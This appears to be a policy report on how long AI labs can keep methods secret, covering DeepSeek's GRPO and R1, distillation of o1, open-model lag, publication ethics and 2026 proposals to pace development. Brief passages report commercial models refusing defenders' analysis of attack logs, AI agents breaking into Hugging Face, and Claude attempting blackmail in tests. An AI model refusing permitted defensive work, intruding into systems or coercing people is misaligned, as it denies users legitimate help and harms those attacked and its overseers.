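The core of R1's training is an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek published in February 2024, seven months before o1. It is a form of reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and works as follows:

1. A program gives each of a group of attempts at the same problem a reward, *r*, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
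2. The program compares each reward with the rest of the group by calculating an advantage, A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation).
3. Training makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of attempts with a negative advantage less likely. A cap limits the size of each change, and a penalty stops the model from drifting too far from a reference copy.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training therefore makes the right attempts more likely and, with a weaker effect per attempt, the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

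The usual algorithm before GRPO needed a second large network to predict how well the model should do. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves much memory and computation.

DeepSeek first applied this process to its V3 model without showing it any worked examples of long reasoning. The result, R1-Zero, went from solving about 16% of AIME problems to 71%. Its chains of thought grew longer during training, and it began to recheck its own steps, although nobody had programmed it to do either. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages.

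For R1 itself, DeepSeek added several stages. It began by training V3 on a few thousand readable examples, then ran reinforcement learning with an extra reward for staying in one language. It used the resulting model to generate new solutions, kept the good ones, and combined them with other material into about 800,000 examples. It then trained V3 on those examples and finished with another round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems.

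OpenAI has never published o1's algorithm, so nobody outside can say how closely DeepSeek's recipe matches it.

### Why it took months and not years

Public research accounts for much of the speed with which rivals caught up. DeepSeek had its algorithm, GRPO, before o1 appeared, and the Stanford method that sources compared to Strawberry was already two years old. Still, neither had produced anything like o1. When DeepSeek introduced GRPO, the algorithm raised a small model's score on a standard set of mathematics problems by only about five percentage points.

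One change in between was that developers had stronger models to start from. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has only a 15% chance of getting it right at least once in 16 attempts, so it usually learns nothing. A model that solves it 16% of the time has a 94% chance. Once several companies had models good enough to succeed occasionally, the idea was ripe in the sense used in the earlier waiting-time model, and the same simple training could work for all of them.

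Rivals were already working on reasoning. Reuters reported in July 2024 that Google, Meta, Microsoft and most academic AI labs were trying various ways to improve it. Epoch AI points out that DeepSeek's V3, released that December, was trained partly using an early version of R1 built on an older model, so DeepSeek's project must have been well under way some time before R1's release.

Rivals lacked proof that any of this would work. Researchers disagreed about whether language models could learn to plan and reason, and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, often said they couldn't. OpenAI's graphs showed that a company could spend more on this kind of training and expect better results. This is an example of the demonstration effect. The idea's ripeness alone doesn't easily explain why no rival released such a model in the first eight months of 2024 and five did in the next six.

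However, the cluster of releases probably exaggerates the effect. Companies time their announcements to respond to one another, so some may have rushed out previews of projects they would otherwise have kept secret for longer. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the technique within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If the rumour is true, Anthropic must have had nearly everything in place beforehand.

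The leaks seem to have mattered less. The July report pointed rivals to post-training and the Stanford paper two months early, but it contained no usable method, and GRPO had appeared before the report did. Researchers who changed employers may have passed on more than journalists did, though there is no public evidence that this happened with o1.

OpenAI's silence did mislead some people. Many outsiders guessed that o1 relied on tree search, in which a program explores branching lines of reasoning, or on a second model that graded every step. DeepSeek tried both and reported that neither worked well for it. Moonshot's paper on Kimi k1.5, published at the same time, also described good results without them. A fuller announcement in September might have saved these groups weeks or months of experiments.

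These causes most likely worked together. Published work and strong starting models made the method feasible for other labs, and companies put serious effort into it because o1 had shown that it worked. DeepSeek then published its own version, so other labs no longer had to work the method out themselves.

### Copying o1's answers

Some groups took a shortcut by using o1's own output. *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes a model, built by researchers in Shanghai and New York, that slightly outscored o1-preview on the AIME ten weeks after o1-preview's release. The researchers' previous attempt had used tree search to create long chains of reasoning, which is slow and expensive. This time they asked o1 to produce them.

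They selected olympiad-level problems with numerical answers and started from Qwen2.5-Math-72B, an open model from Alibaba that was already strong at mathematics. They first trained it on detailed step-by-step solutions that another OpenAI model had rewritten, then trained it to imitate tens of thousands of long solutions from o1. They used no reinforcement learning.

The finished model solved 13 of 30 AIME problems, against 12 for o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model that specialises in technical subjects. Its one-problem lead over o1-preview could easily be luck. On a set of 500 problems, it scored 87.2%, between o1-preview's 85.5% and o1-mini's 90%.

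This is distillation, and it shows how easily a rival can copy a capability. It doesn't show how soon the group would have found the method independently, because the hardest part came from o1. Without o1, the group would have had to go back to tree search or find a way to make a model develop long reasoning for itself. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this reliance on o1, argue that a distilled model can't go far beyond its teacher, and complain that other groups were distilling o1 without admitting it. By late November, Moonshot, DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Kunlun, had all announced reasoning models, but the paper doesn't show which of these, if any, relied on copying.

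R1-Zero is better evidence of independent work, since it learned to reason without any examples to imitate. But its starting model was trained on a large part of the internet, which by 2024 contained plenty of text from OpenAI's models. Epoch AI mentions software that compares the words and phrases different models tend to use. The results suggest that DeepSeek may have trained on OpenAI's output at one time and later switched to Google's. Epoch is unsure how much weight to give this evidence, partly because similar evidence suggests that Anthropic's models may have been trained on output from DeepSeek's.

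Distillation has since grown in scale. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of training on output from its Claude models. MiniMax allegedly collected at least ten million exchanges, which Epoch AI estimates could amount to 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). DeepSeek used only about four billion tokens of examples to pass R1's abilities on to smaller models. Trained on those examples, a 32-billion-parameter model solved 72.6% of AIME problems, close to R1's own score, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved only 28.9%.

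A developer can make copying harder by hiding the chain of thought, limiting how much each customer can use, or not releasing its best model.

### Secrecy before the release

OpenAI's secret lasted much longer before o1's release than after it. About ten months passed between the first reports of Q* and the launch of o1, and no rival released a comparable model in that time. Rivals' previews began to appear nine weeks after the launch.

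Before OpenAI's launch in September 2024, rivals had heard rumours but had no product to test or distil, and no proof that the approach was worth a large investment. The launch gave them both, and OpenAI could then withhold only the details. By releasing the product, OpenAI therefore lost much of the protection that secrecy had provided.

The comparison is imperfect because Q* may have been only an early piece of the method in 2023, and OpenAI may not have had a working version of o1 until well into 2024. Rivals' starting models were also improving, so a search that began in September 2024 was bound to go faster than one that began a year earlier.

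Keeping a product back is costly for a company that needs revenue and investors. Woo and colleagues linked the push to launch Strawberry to OpenAI's efforts to raise more capital, and Reuters found that the company had been hinting to developers and others for months that it was about to release something much better at reasoning. But a lab can still use an unreleased model internally. OpenAI was already using Strawberry to help build Orion, and a lab that can use a method to improve its next model has less reason to rush the current one to market.

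### AlphaFold 2 and GPT-3

A similar pattern had appeared in biology. In late 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won a contest for predicting the shapes of proteins by a wide margin. DeepMind described the system's general design but not its exact architecture or training method. Within seven months, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which came fairly close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. Both groups published their papers on 15 July 2021, so the academics had worked without DeepMind's full account.

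Epoch AI scored how closely each system's predicted protein shapes matched the real ones. AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%, and RoseTTAFold, which used perhaps half as much compute, scored 80.3%. RoseTTAFold's academic developers had reproduced the central ideas but not all of the accuracy. As with flow matching, the refinements took longer to spread than the main idea.

Replicating OpenAI's GPT-3 took longer even though OpenAI published more. Its 2020 paper gave the model's design and training settings, but OpenAI kept the code and weights private. EleutherAI, a mostly volunteer group, began writing its own code in December 2020. In February 2022 it released a model with 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Meta matched GPT-3's size in May 2022, two years after the original.

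EleutherAI copied many of GPT-3's settings because it couldn't afford to test alternatives. Rough estimates suggest this saved it about two weeks, and that OpenAI's code would have saved it another two months. Meta had more experienced engineers, so the code might have saved it only two weeks. These estimates are very uncertain, and the code could have saved EleutherAI anywhere from one to six months. Still, the savings are small compared with a two-year delay, most of which came from the need for money, chips and skilled people.

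### How much do secret methods contribute?

If compute matters more than methods, even perfect secrecy would protect only a small part of a company's lead. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate the effects of compute and methods using data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The data included each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

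They fitted the equation

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε,

where *y* is the model's score after a correction for guessing and *c* is its training compute. The term δ covers progress that all developers share in a given period. The "secret sauce" is ν, the amount by which one company's models do better than their compute and release date would predict. Whatever is left over for an individual model goes into ε.

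Any of these effects can be converted into an equivalent multiple of compute. The estimate of β is 0.789, and the shared effect for the last period is 0.692, so shared progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5. By the same calculation, Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers' models did, and DeepSeek's used it 2.3 times as efficiently.

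At the frontier, these factors are small next to the growth in compute. The best model at the start of the period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best at the end was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used roughly 5,000 times as much compute. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the first model's performance and 88% of the second's to scale, hence their headline range of 80–90%. Between the two models, the left side of the equation rose by 2.5. Extra compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta only 0.3, while GPT-4.5's poor efficiency for an OpenAI model subtracted 1.3.

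Secret methods may be worth more than a fifth of a lab's lead, because the study leaves out the most valuable secret method of the period. It excludes ten reasoning models, including o1, since training compute doesn't count the computation they use while reasoning. Mertens and colleagues report that when these models are added, scale explains less of the progress at the frontier but remains the largest factor.

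The company effects are also a poor measure of secrets. They include good data, skilled engineering and help from stronger "teacher" models as well as hidden techniques. A secret that several labs had found independently would count as shared progress instead, and one that made much larger training runs possible would count partly as scale. OpenAI's estimated advantage corresponds to about ten times the efficiency of small developers, but the standard error is nearly as large as the estimate, so the true advantage could be close to zero. Anthropic's figure is just as uncertain. The compute figures for many large closed models, including GPT-4.5, are outsiders' guesses, though the main result holds without them.

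Methods mattered more for small models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell by a factor of 50, with company advantages and shared progress contributing about equally. Withholding an efficiency technique may therefore do little to slow a developer's largest rivals at the frontier but may do more to keep a given capability expensive for everyone else.

### When the rival has a tenth of the compute

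Epoch AI asked whether companies with much less compute can keep up by copying. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

Copying a method removes the leader's advantage from that method but leaves the difference in compute. Suppose a leader has ten times as much compute as its rival, plus a secret method that makes compute ten times as productive. The leader is effectively 100 times ahead. Once the rival learns the method, it is still ten times behind, and it can't match the leader unless it finds something the leader doesn't have.

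Large labs also read smaller labs' papers and hire their researchers, so a technique from a poorer company soon helps richer ones. A rival that learned a method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a new model, while the leader kept improving its own. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could copy everything important.

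Distillation is more promising for a company that is short of compute, because it transfers results that the leader has already used compute to get. Epoch AI guesses that it shrinks the gap several-fold but doesn't close it. The evidence is patchy, and Epoch doesn't rule out that a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could let a smaller company catch up.

The record of open models, whose weights anyone can download, fits the view that methods spread faster than compute. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses a set of unusual programming tasks called WeirdML and finds that an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4, which depended heavily on scale. DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, came four months after o1-preview. But two models don't establish a rule, and there were more well-funded developers by 2024, which could also explain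 the shorter gap.

### The lag of open models

Epoch AI also found that open models in general trailed closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open model and looked for the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The lag is six months under a stricter test, which requires the open model to score higher than the model it is catching up with.

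The lag varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months for a visual reasoning test based on furniture assembly. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of four to seven months on its own cyber tests, down from six to ten months for earlier open models. General averages of the lag may also be too low, because open models tend to do better on public benchmarks than on private ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

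The lag in these figures can be shorter or longer than the time a method stays secret. It is shorter when an open model matches the leader through distillation, better data or a different technique while its developer still doesn't know how the leader did it. It is longer when a company knows the method for months before it has the chips or the time to train a competitive model. If the rumour about Anthropic is right, it had reasoning models working two weeks after o1's announcement but didn't release one until five and a half months after the announcement.

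Measuring the lag from a model's release also understates how long a lab had an advantage. Suppose a lab finds a method in January, releases a model that uses it in September and sees an open model match it the following January. The measured lag is four months, although the lab had the advantage for a year. Leading companies don't always release their most capable models, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and the comparison leaves out unreleased models.

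## Whom does withholding delay, and what does it cost?

The lag between leaders and followers varies widely around the average. A well-funded rival may match a withheld method within months, while a university laboratory or a small security company may take much longer. Whether secrecy makes anyone safer depends on which groups it delays and what they would have done with the method.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a way to judge whom publication helps when people could misuse the research. Publication helps attackers only if they wouldn't have obtained the knowledge anyway and can apply it. For it to help defenders, the same two conditions must hold, and there must also be a defence that works and a practical way to get people to adopt it.

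Publication most helps groups of middling ability, because less capable groups can't use the research and more capable ones would have found it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone", and where it falls depends on what researchers release. An original insight helps strong teams that couldn't quite have reached it alone. Code helps weaker teams, and trained weights help those who can't afford to train a model.

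Shevlane and Dafoe wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, a language model whose full version OpenAI held back in 2019 because it feared people would mass-produce fake text with it. Critics of that decision borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers often publish software flaws because attackers would find them anyway and the software's maker can fix them. A software fix usually takes a few weeks to write and can reach every user automatically.

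Misuse of AI more often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, and no software patch can fix people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. They considered only deliberate misuse and left out the scientific and economic benefits of openness, so their conclusion doesn't settle whether publication is beneficial overall.

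In some cases, they note, the defenders will be large technology companies such as Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and may well find the insight themselves, so publication does little for them. Secrecy harms defenders much more when they are thousands of small organisations with no AI researchers.

### A model of unequal delay

Commey models that second situation. Neither capable adversaries, such as a state agency or an organised criminal group, nor scattered defenders can use a restricted model, and each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so the average waits are about 13 and 17 months.

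As in the earlier waiting-time model, the probability that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt), where λ is its rate. If the developer releases the model at once, both groups have it from the start. At time *t*, release has therefore added an expected capability of

ΔC = q·e^(−λt),

where *q* is how useful the model is to that group. If *q* is one for both groups, after a year release has added e^(−0.95), or 0.39 units, for adversaries and e^(−0.70), or 0.50 units, for defenders. Most adversaries would have found a substitute by then, so the developer's restriction mainly holds back defenders. In this model, restriction gives adversaries an advantage in access whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

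That doesn't mean release is the better policy. In Commey's own baseline, the model is slightly more useful to adversaries, which narrows the difference to 0.43 against 0.47. If defenders find substitutes faster, at 1.5 a year against 0.2 for adversaries, release adds 0.22 units for defenders and 0.82 for adversaries.

A third group, the opportunists, would misuse a model if they could download it but wouldn't go to any trouble to find a substitute. Restricting access remains almost fully effective against them. A developer can therefore have good reason to keep a model from casual criminals even if secrecy won't stop a hostile government.

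Commey then compares four policies: access through the developer's own servers, early access for chosen defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with safeguards were best in 44%, early access for defenders in 31%, the developer's servers in 18%, and minimally restricted weights in 7%.

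These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose. When he widened them, the share for the developer's servers rose from 18% to 32%. Nobody has measured either group's search rate, so the model is more useful for showing what a developer would need to find out than for choosing a policy.

It also concerns finished weights, not methods. Small defenders who learned a training method would have to wait for another organisation to build a model with it and give them access, so the figure of 0.50 for defenders is probably too high for a published method, at least over a single year.

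Restrictions can hamper defenders, as an incident in July 2026 showed. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the company's staff tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open model run on their own machines. Product safeguards blocked the analysis, not a withheld method, but defenders without an open alternative would have had no model to do the work.

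### "Someone else will find it anyway"

Developers who want to publish a risky idea often argue that somebody else will soon find it. They are claiming both that the discovery is inevitable and that its date doesn't matter. The record of independent discovery gives the first claim decent support for many AI methods, but the second needs separate evidence.

Suppose attackers can use a method as soon as they learn of it, and defenders need nine months to prepare. If the developer publishes today, attackers have nine months before defenses are ready. If the developer instead warns defenders today and a rival publishes the method six months later, attackers have only three months. The delay shortens that period by two-thirds, even though the rival was certain to discover the method.

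The benefit disappears if defenders learn about the method only when the rival publishes it, because their nine months start then. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) make a similar point in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*. They accept that another group may well release a technology anyway, but think a delay could still make a substantial difference if it gives people time to build defences.

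The best-known argument over inevitability in AI concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Paul Christiano worked on the technique at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a first step towards systems that do what people want. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, and critics argued that RLHF had made AI more profitable and so hastened the development of dangerous systems.

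In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended the research because he thought other developers were "definitely going to" use RLHF sooner or later, and that having it early let safety researchers move on to harder problems. One reader objected that if others would have done it anyway, the work had achieved nothing for safety. The reply was that "doing things sooner matters a lot", and that making things happen sooner is the main effect of most science and engineering.

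That reply is right, but it applies to harm as well as benefit. If RLHF arrived a year early, any commercial pressure it caused also came a year early. A researcher who claims credit for the head start can't dismiss the damage as inevitable. A commenter named Oliver recalled that people who defended RLHF research had also told him it might well not have happened without them.

Christiano offered what he called a wild guess that his work had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought it forward by one to four weeks, while Oliver estimated eight to 16. Oliver thought the product had drawn about $10 billion of extra investment into AI and started a race between Google and Microsoft.

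Oliver and Christiano disagreed partly about what would have replaced RLHF. Oliver pointed out that Anthropic, which had many of the same staff, was the only other leading lab to have built the necessary system before ChatGPT. Christiano thought that training on examples of good conversations would have worked nearly as well. Neither could test this. Much of ChatGPT's effect also came from the release of a free and convenient product, which a developer could have held back even after publishing the method.

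Christiano also doubted that delaying progress early gains much. He expected most useful safety research to happen once researchers could study systems close to the dangerous ones, and noted that little such work was under way in 2018. Slow early progress might also lead to a faster and more abrupt catch-up later. If he is right, a month of delay shortly before a dangerous capability appears is worth more than a month several years earlier, but a developer may not know how close that capability is.

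Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument from inevitability in a different way. They think researchers should ignore the possibility that another group will publish, and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise each group may publish because it expects the others to, even if they would all prefer that nobody published. Withholding by the whole field could delay rivals much longer. In the earlier example with five rivals, each waits an average of six months if the first to rediscover the idea publishes it, and 30 months if nobody does.

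This is a sensible question for a conference or industry body writing common rules, but it is less helpful to a developer acting alone. If a rival has already submitted the same method to a journal, withholding delays the method's release by a few weeks at most, whatever the rival ought to have done.

### Time for safeguards and a longer lead

The case for secrecy rests on what people do with the delay. One use is to give a few trusted defenders the material early. Commey calculates the chance that they put a defence in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer releases the material to everyone:

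P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where μ is the rate at which the chosen defenders finish their work, λ is the adversaries' rate and τ is the length of the head start in years. In Commey's baseline, μ is 2.5 a year, or about five months on average. A six-month head start then succeeds 60% of the time and a one-year head start 70%. A longer one adds almost nothing, because most of the failures come from adversaries who were faster. If defenders take two years on average and adversaries three months, a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time.

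The developer can also use the delay to take more care with its own work. Bostrom (2017) argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that if everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in compute and data, and the race becomes closer. Suppose a finished system needs six more months of work before its makers can control it. A developer with a long lead can stop and do that work, but in a close race it would fall behind a less careful rival. Similarly, only a developer with a lead can adopt a safety measure that makes its system much slower and still stay ahead.

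The earlier waiting-time model gives a rough idea of how often secrecy would protect such a pause. With five rivals, the first finds the withheld idea after an average of six months, so the chance that none of them finds it during a six-month pause is e^(−1), or 37%. A particular careless rival, with an average wait of 30 months, has an 82% chance of not finding it in that time. Secrecy is less likely to protect the pause if the idea is ripe, and more likely to if rivals still need months to train a model after they find the idea.

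Having fewer capable developers also lowers the chance that one of them will go ahead without safeguards. Bostrom expects at least one competitor in a large enough group to do so, and thinks a large group would find it harder to agree on limits.

Secrecy is therefore easiest to defend when a method is clearly dangerous, few groups could find it soon, and its holder has specific safety work to do in the meantime. The last condition is the least reliable, because nothing forces a company to use its lead for safety rather than to build a stronger model or win customers. A lead that lets a careful developer pause would also let an ambitious one take control of a powerful technology, and Bostrom lists a reduction in that risk among the effects of openness.

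### What secrecy costs

Teams that can't read one another's results have to repeat the same work. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post, describes how each lab would need its own copy of every safety team if labs kept their findings to themselves. Duplicating research that makes models more capable wastes the companies' resources, but people who want slower progress may welcome it. The only possible advantage of duplicating safety research is that a lab might understand a technique better if its own staff developed it.

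The worst result would be a dangerous model that another lab already knew how to make safer. Bostrom assumed in 2017 that safety research would be fairly open in any case. *On closed-door AI safety research* reports that this is only partly true. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished. Leo Gao, who worked there on long-term risks, said that most research on catastrophic risk was published, though he said his experience might not be typical. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance to publishing research that drew attention to such risks.

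A lead researcher at Anthropic described staff as "generally very free to publish" but said teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. The post's author thinks lack of time and other innocent reasons probably explain most unpublished safety work, and calls parts of the post speculative.

Labs also have commercial reasons to hold back. A lab may want to be known as the only safe one, or may not want to publish a safety technique it finds too expensive to use. The post cites a 2025 study of driverless-car companies in which Sandhaus and colleagues found that staff regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. Disclosure can also bring bad publicity. One commenter on the post recalled that many news articles attacked Claude after Anthropic itself reported that the model had attempted blackmail in tests.

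Outsiders can't easily check a company's motives for secrecy. Commey points out that restricted access protects a developer's revenue whether or not it improves security, so a company may choose more secrecy than is good for society. A company can also be too open, releasing a model to weaken a competitor while other people bear the harm. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest that established procedures for publication decisions would make it harder for labs to use the risk of misuse as an excuse for secrecy. They also warn that less openness could concentrate control of AI in a few wealthy research groups and countries.

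Published research also shows outsiders what a lab is working on, which they need to know to hold it responsible for safety. Without it, academics may repeat work that a company finished a year earlier, or avoid an important question because they assume a company has already answered it. Many academics also fall within the Goldilocks zone for methods that take large experiments to discover, because they can test and improve such a method once they know it but can't afford to find it.

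The best argument for openness is that if the most capable rivals and governments will have a method within months anyway, secrecy mainly delays academics, small companies and outside critics, who are most likely to find its faults. Withholding the method hurts these groups immediately, while the gain in safety depends on how long others take to rediscover it and what the developer does in that time.

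Both sides can accept different rules for different findings. Bostrom favours openness about safety techniques and about a developer's goals, even though he worries about openness in algorithms. But it is hard to decide which rule applies to a finding. RLHF began as safety research and became part of a very successful product. A commenter on the post about unpublished safety work raised the same problem with scalable oversight, which covers ways for people to supervise AI on tasks they can't easily judge themselves. This work makes up much of the labs' safety research, and the commenter thought labs would be reluctant to publish it because it also makes models more capable.

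## Can developers within one country agree, or be made, to withhold research?

Rules about what to publish help little unless a developer's rivals follow them too. A developer can try to restrain rivals through private legal rights or agreements, or a government can compel them. Lawmakers designed most of the existing legal tools to stop copying, exports or sales, so few apply to a second developer that finds a method independently and uses it domestically. The table shows the legal position in the United States.

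| Instrument | What triggers it | Does it bind an independent discoverer? |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-secret law | Obtaining or using a secret by improper means | No |
| Patent | Making, using or selling the invention | Yes, but the owner has to publish the method |
| Agreement between developers | Joining it | Only one that has joined |
| Patent secrecy order | Applying for a patent | Only one that also applies, or knows of the order |
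| Atomic Energy Act | Holding information of a kind the Act names | Yes, but only on nuclear subjects |
| Export controls | Sending listed technology abroad or sharing it with foreign nationals | Yes, until someone publishes the technology |
| 2026 interventions in model releases | Offering a finished model to customers | Not as regards the method |

### Trade secrets and patents

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner of a secret can sue anyone who obtained it by improper means, such as theft, bribery or breach of a duty of confidence. The owner must have taken reasonable steps to guard the secret, and the secret must have value because others don't know it. The Act excludes independent derivation and reverse engineering from its definition of improper means. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive also treats independent discovery as lawful.

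In *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), the US Supreme Court decided that state trade-secret laws could exist alongside patents. One worry was that inventors would hide ideas they might otherwise have patented and so made public. The court thought this would do little harm, because others would probably find the same idea before long. It cited Merton's work on multiple discovery, so American secrecy law rests partly on a claim that historical lists of multiple discoveries can't really prove.

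Trade-secret disputes often concern staff who change jobs. If a rival hires a lab's researcher and soon has the same method, the lab has to show that the method came from the researcher. The rival can respond with dated code and experiment logs showing that it developed the method independently. The Act bars courts from stopping someone from taking a job merely because of what they know. California, home to several leading labs, voids most agreements not to join a competitor.

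A patent owner can stop anyone in the country from using the invention, even a rival that came up with it independently, generally until 20 years after filing. US law makes a limited exception for a company that had used the invention commercially for at least a year before the patent application. A lab that keeps a method secret therefore runs some risk that a rival will patent it, although a lab that has used the method commercially for long enough may be able to continue.

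In return, the owner has to explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, and the patent office publishes the explanation. Anyone can then learn the method, including people who will ignore the patent and companies in countries where it doesn't apply. Publication may suit a company that wants revenue, but it defeats the purpose if the company is trying to prevent misuse.

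Patents on AI methods are also hard to obtain and enforce. American courts don't allow patents on abstract mathematical ideas, and in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025) an appeals court rejected patents that merely applied standard machine learning to a new kind of data. Even a lab with a valid patent may never find out that a rival uses its training method on private servers. Google has an American patent on the transformer, but its competitors built their businesses on that design.

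### Review before publication

Cryptographers tried a voluntary review system in the 1980s. After public-key cryptography appeared, the NSA worried that university researchers would publish methods that foreign governments could use. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, convened a study group with the agency's support. In 1981 the group recommended that authors send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask an author to change or withhold a paper, but the author could refuse. George Davida, a computer scientist in the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary review would harm research.

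The system could bind only people who chose to take part. It didn't stop Biham and Shamir, who worked in Israel, from publishing differential cryptanalysis in 1990. Asking an author to stay silent can also reveal to them that the result matters.

Even a willing author can't guarantee secrecy once other people have the paper. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography. Xerox agreed, but a reviewer gave the paper to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

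AI researchers have shown some support for a similar practice. In 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. A strong majority thought that machine-learning institutions should review work for possible harms before publication. But supporting review is a much smaller commitment than accepting a reviewer's veto, and the survey predates the commercial race that ChatGPT started. DeepMind's tighter vetting is also review before publication, but the company's interests are one of the criteria.

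### Calls for a slower pace

In 2026 the leading labs began to discuss limits on development itself. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, researchers, including some at OpenAI, signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt.

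In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked for outside evaluators with the same access as employees, common safety standards and international coordination on the rate of progress. Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and the heads of xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. But the companies kept releasing products in early October.

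In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs had shared safety standards. He wanted governments to make these standards mandatory and suggested that auditors, agencies or international bodies could enforce them. On 22 November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. He gave no figure or starting date for the first limit, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

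Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For *n* tokens, it is

exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a perplexity of two, and a better model would have a lower one.

OpenAI's figures are logarithms of perplexity, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of 37% and GPT-4 40%. Pachocki expects new capabilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, or a probability of about 50%, but doesn't know what they will be. He did not propose that range as the limit.

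Developers that promised to stay within such a limit could still publish whatever research they liked. One advantage of limiting results over keeping methods secret is that the limit binds every participant, however it came by its methods. If two labs independently find a better way to train models, neither may use it to exceed the limit. But both could use it to reach the limit more cheaply, and so could developers that never joined.

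A limit on training very large models might also slow the search for new techniques. Pachocki observes in *An Alien Mind* that significant algorithmic progress tends to go along with access to compute. The effect would be partial at best, because many of the techniques in Barnett's catalogue needed little compute.

Perplexity would be an awkward legal standard on its own. Exame points out that labs test on different data, and that later training can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured after pretraining. Reasoning models gained much of their ability this way. Pachocki therefore wants to combine several measures. One example he gives of a milestone is a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that nobody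 has settled how to measure that milestone or who would verify it.

No lab had agreed to a common limit when Pachocki wrote. Altman linked the proposal to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. In it, the companies promised to develop safety standards and best practices. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that the accord relies on self-regulation and that Trump called it "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable.

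### The antitrust problem

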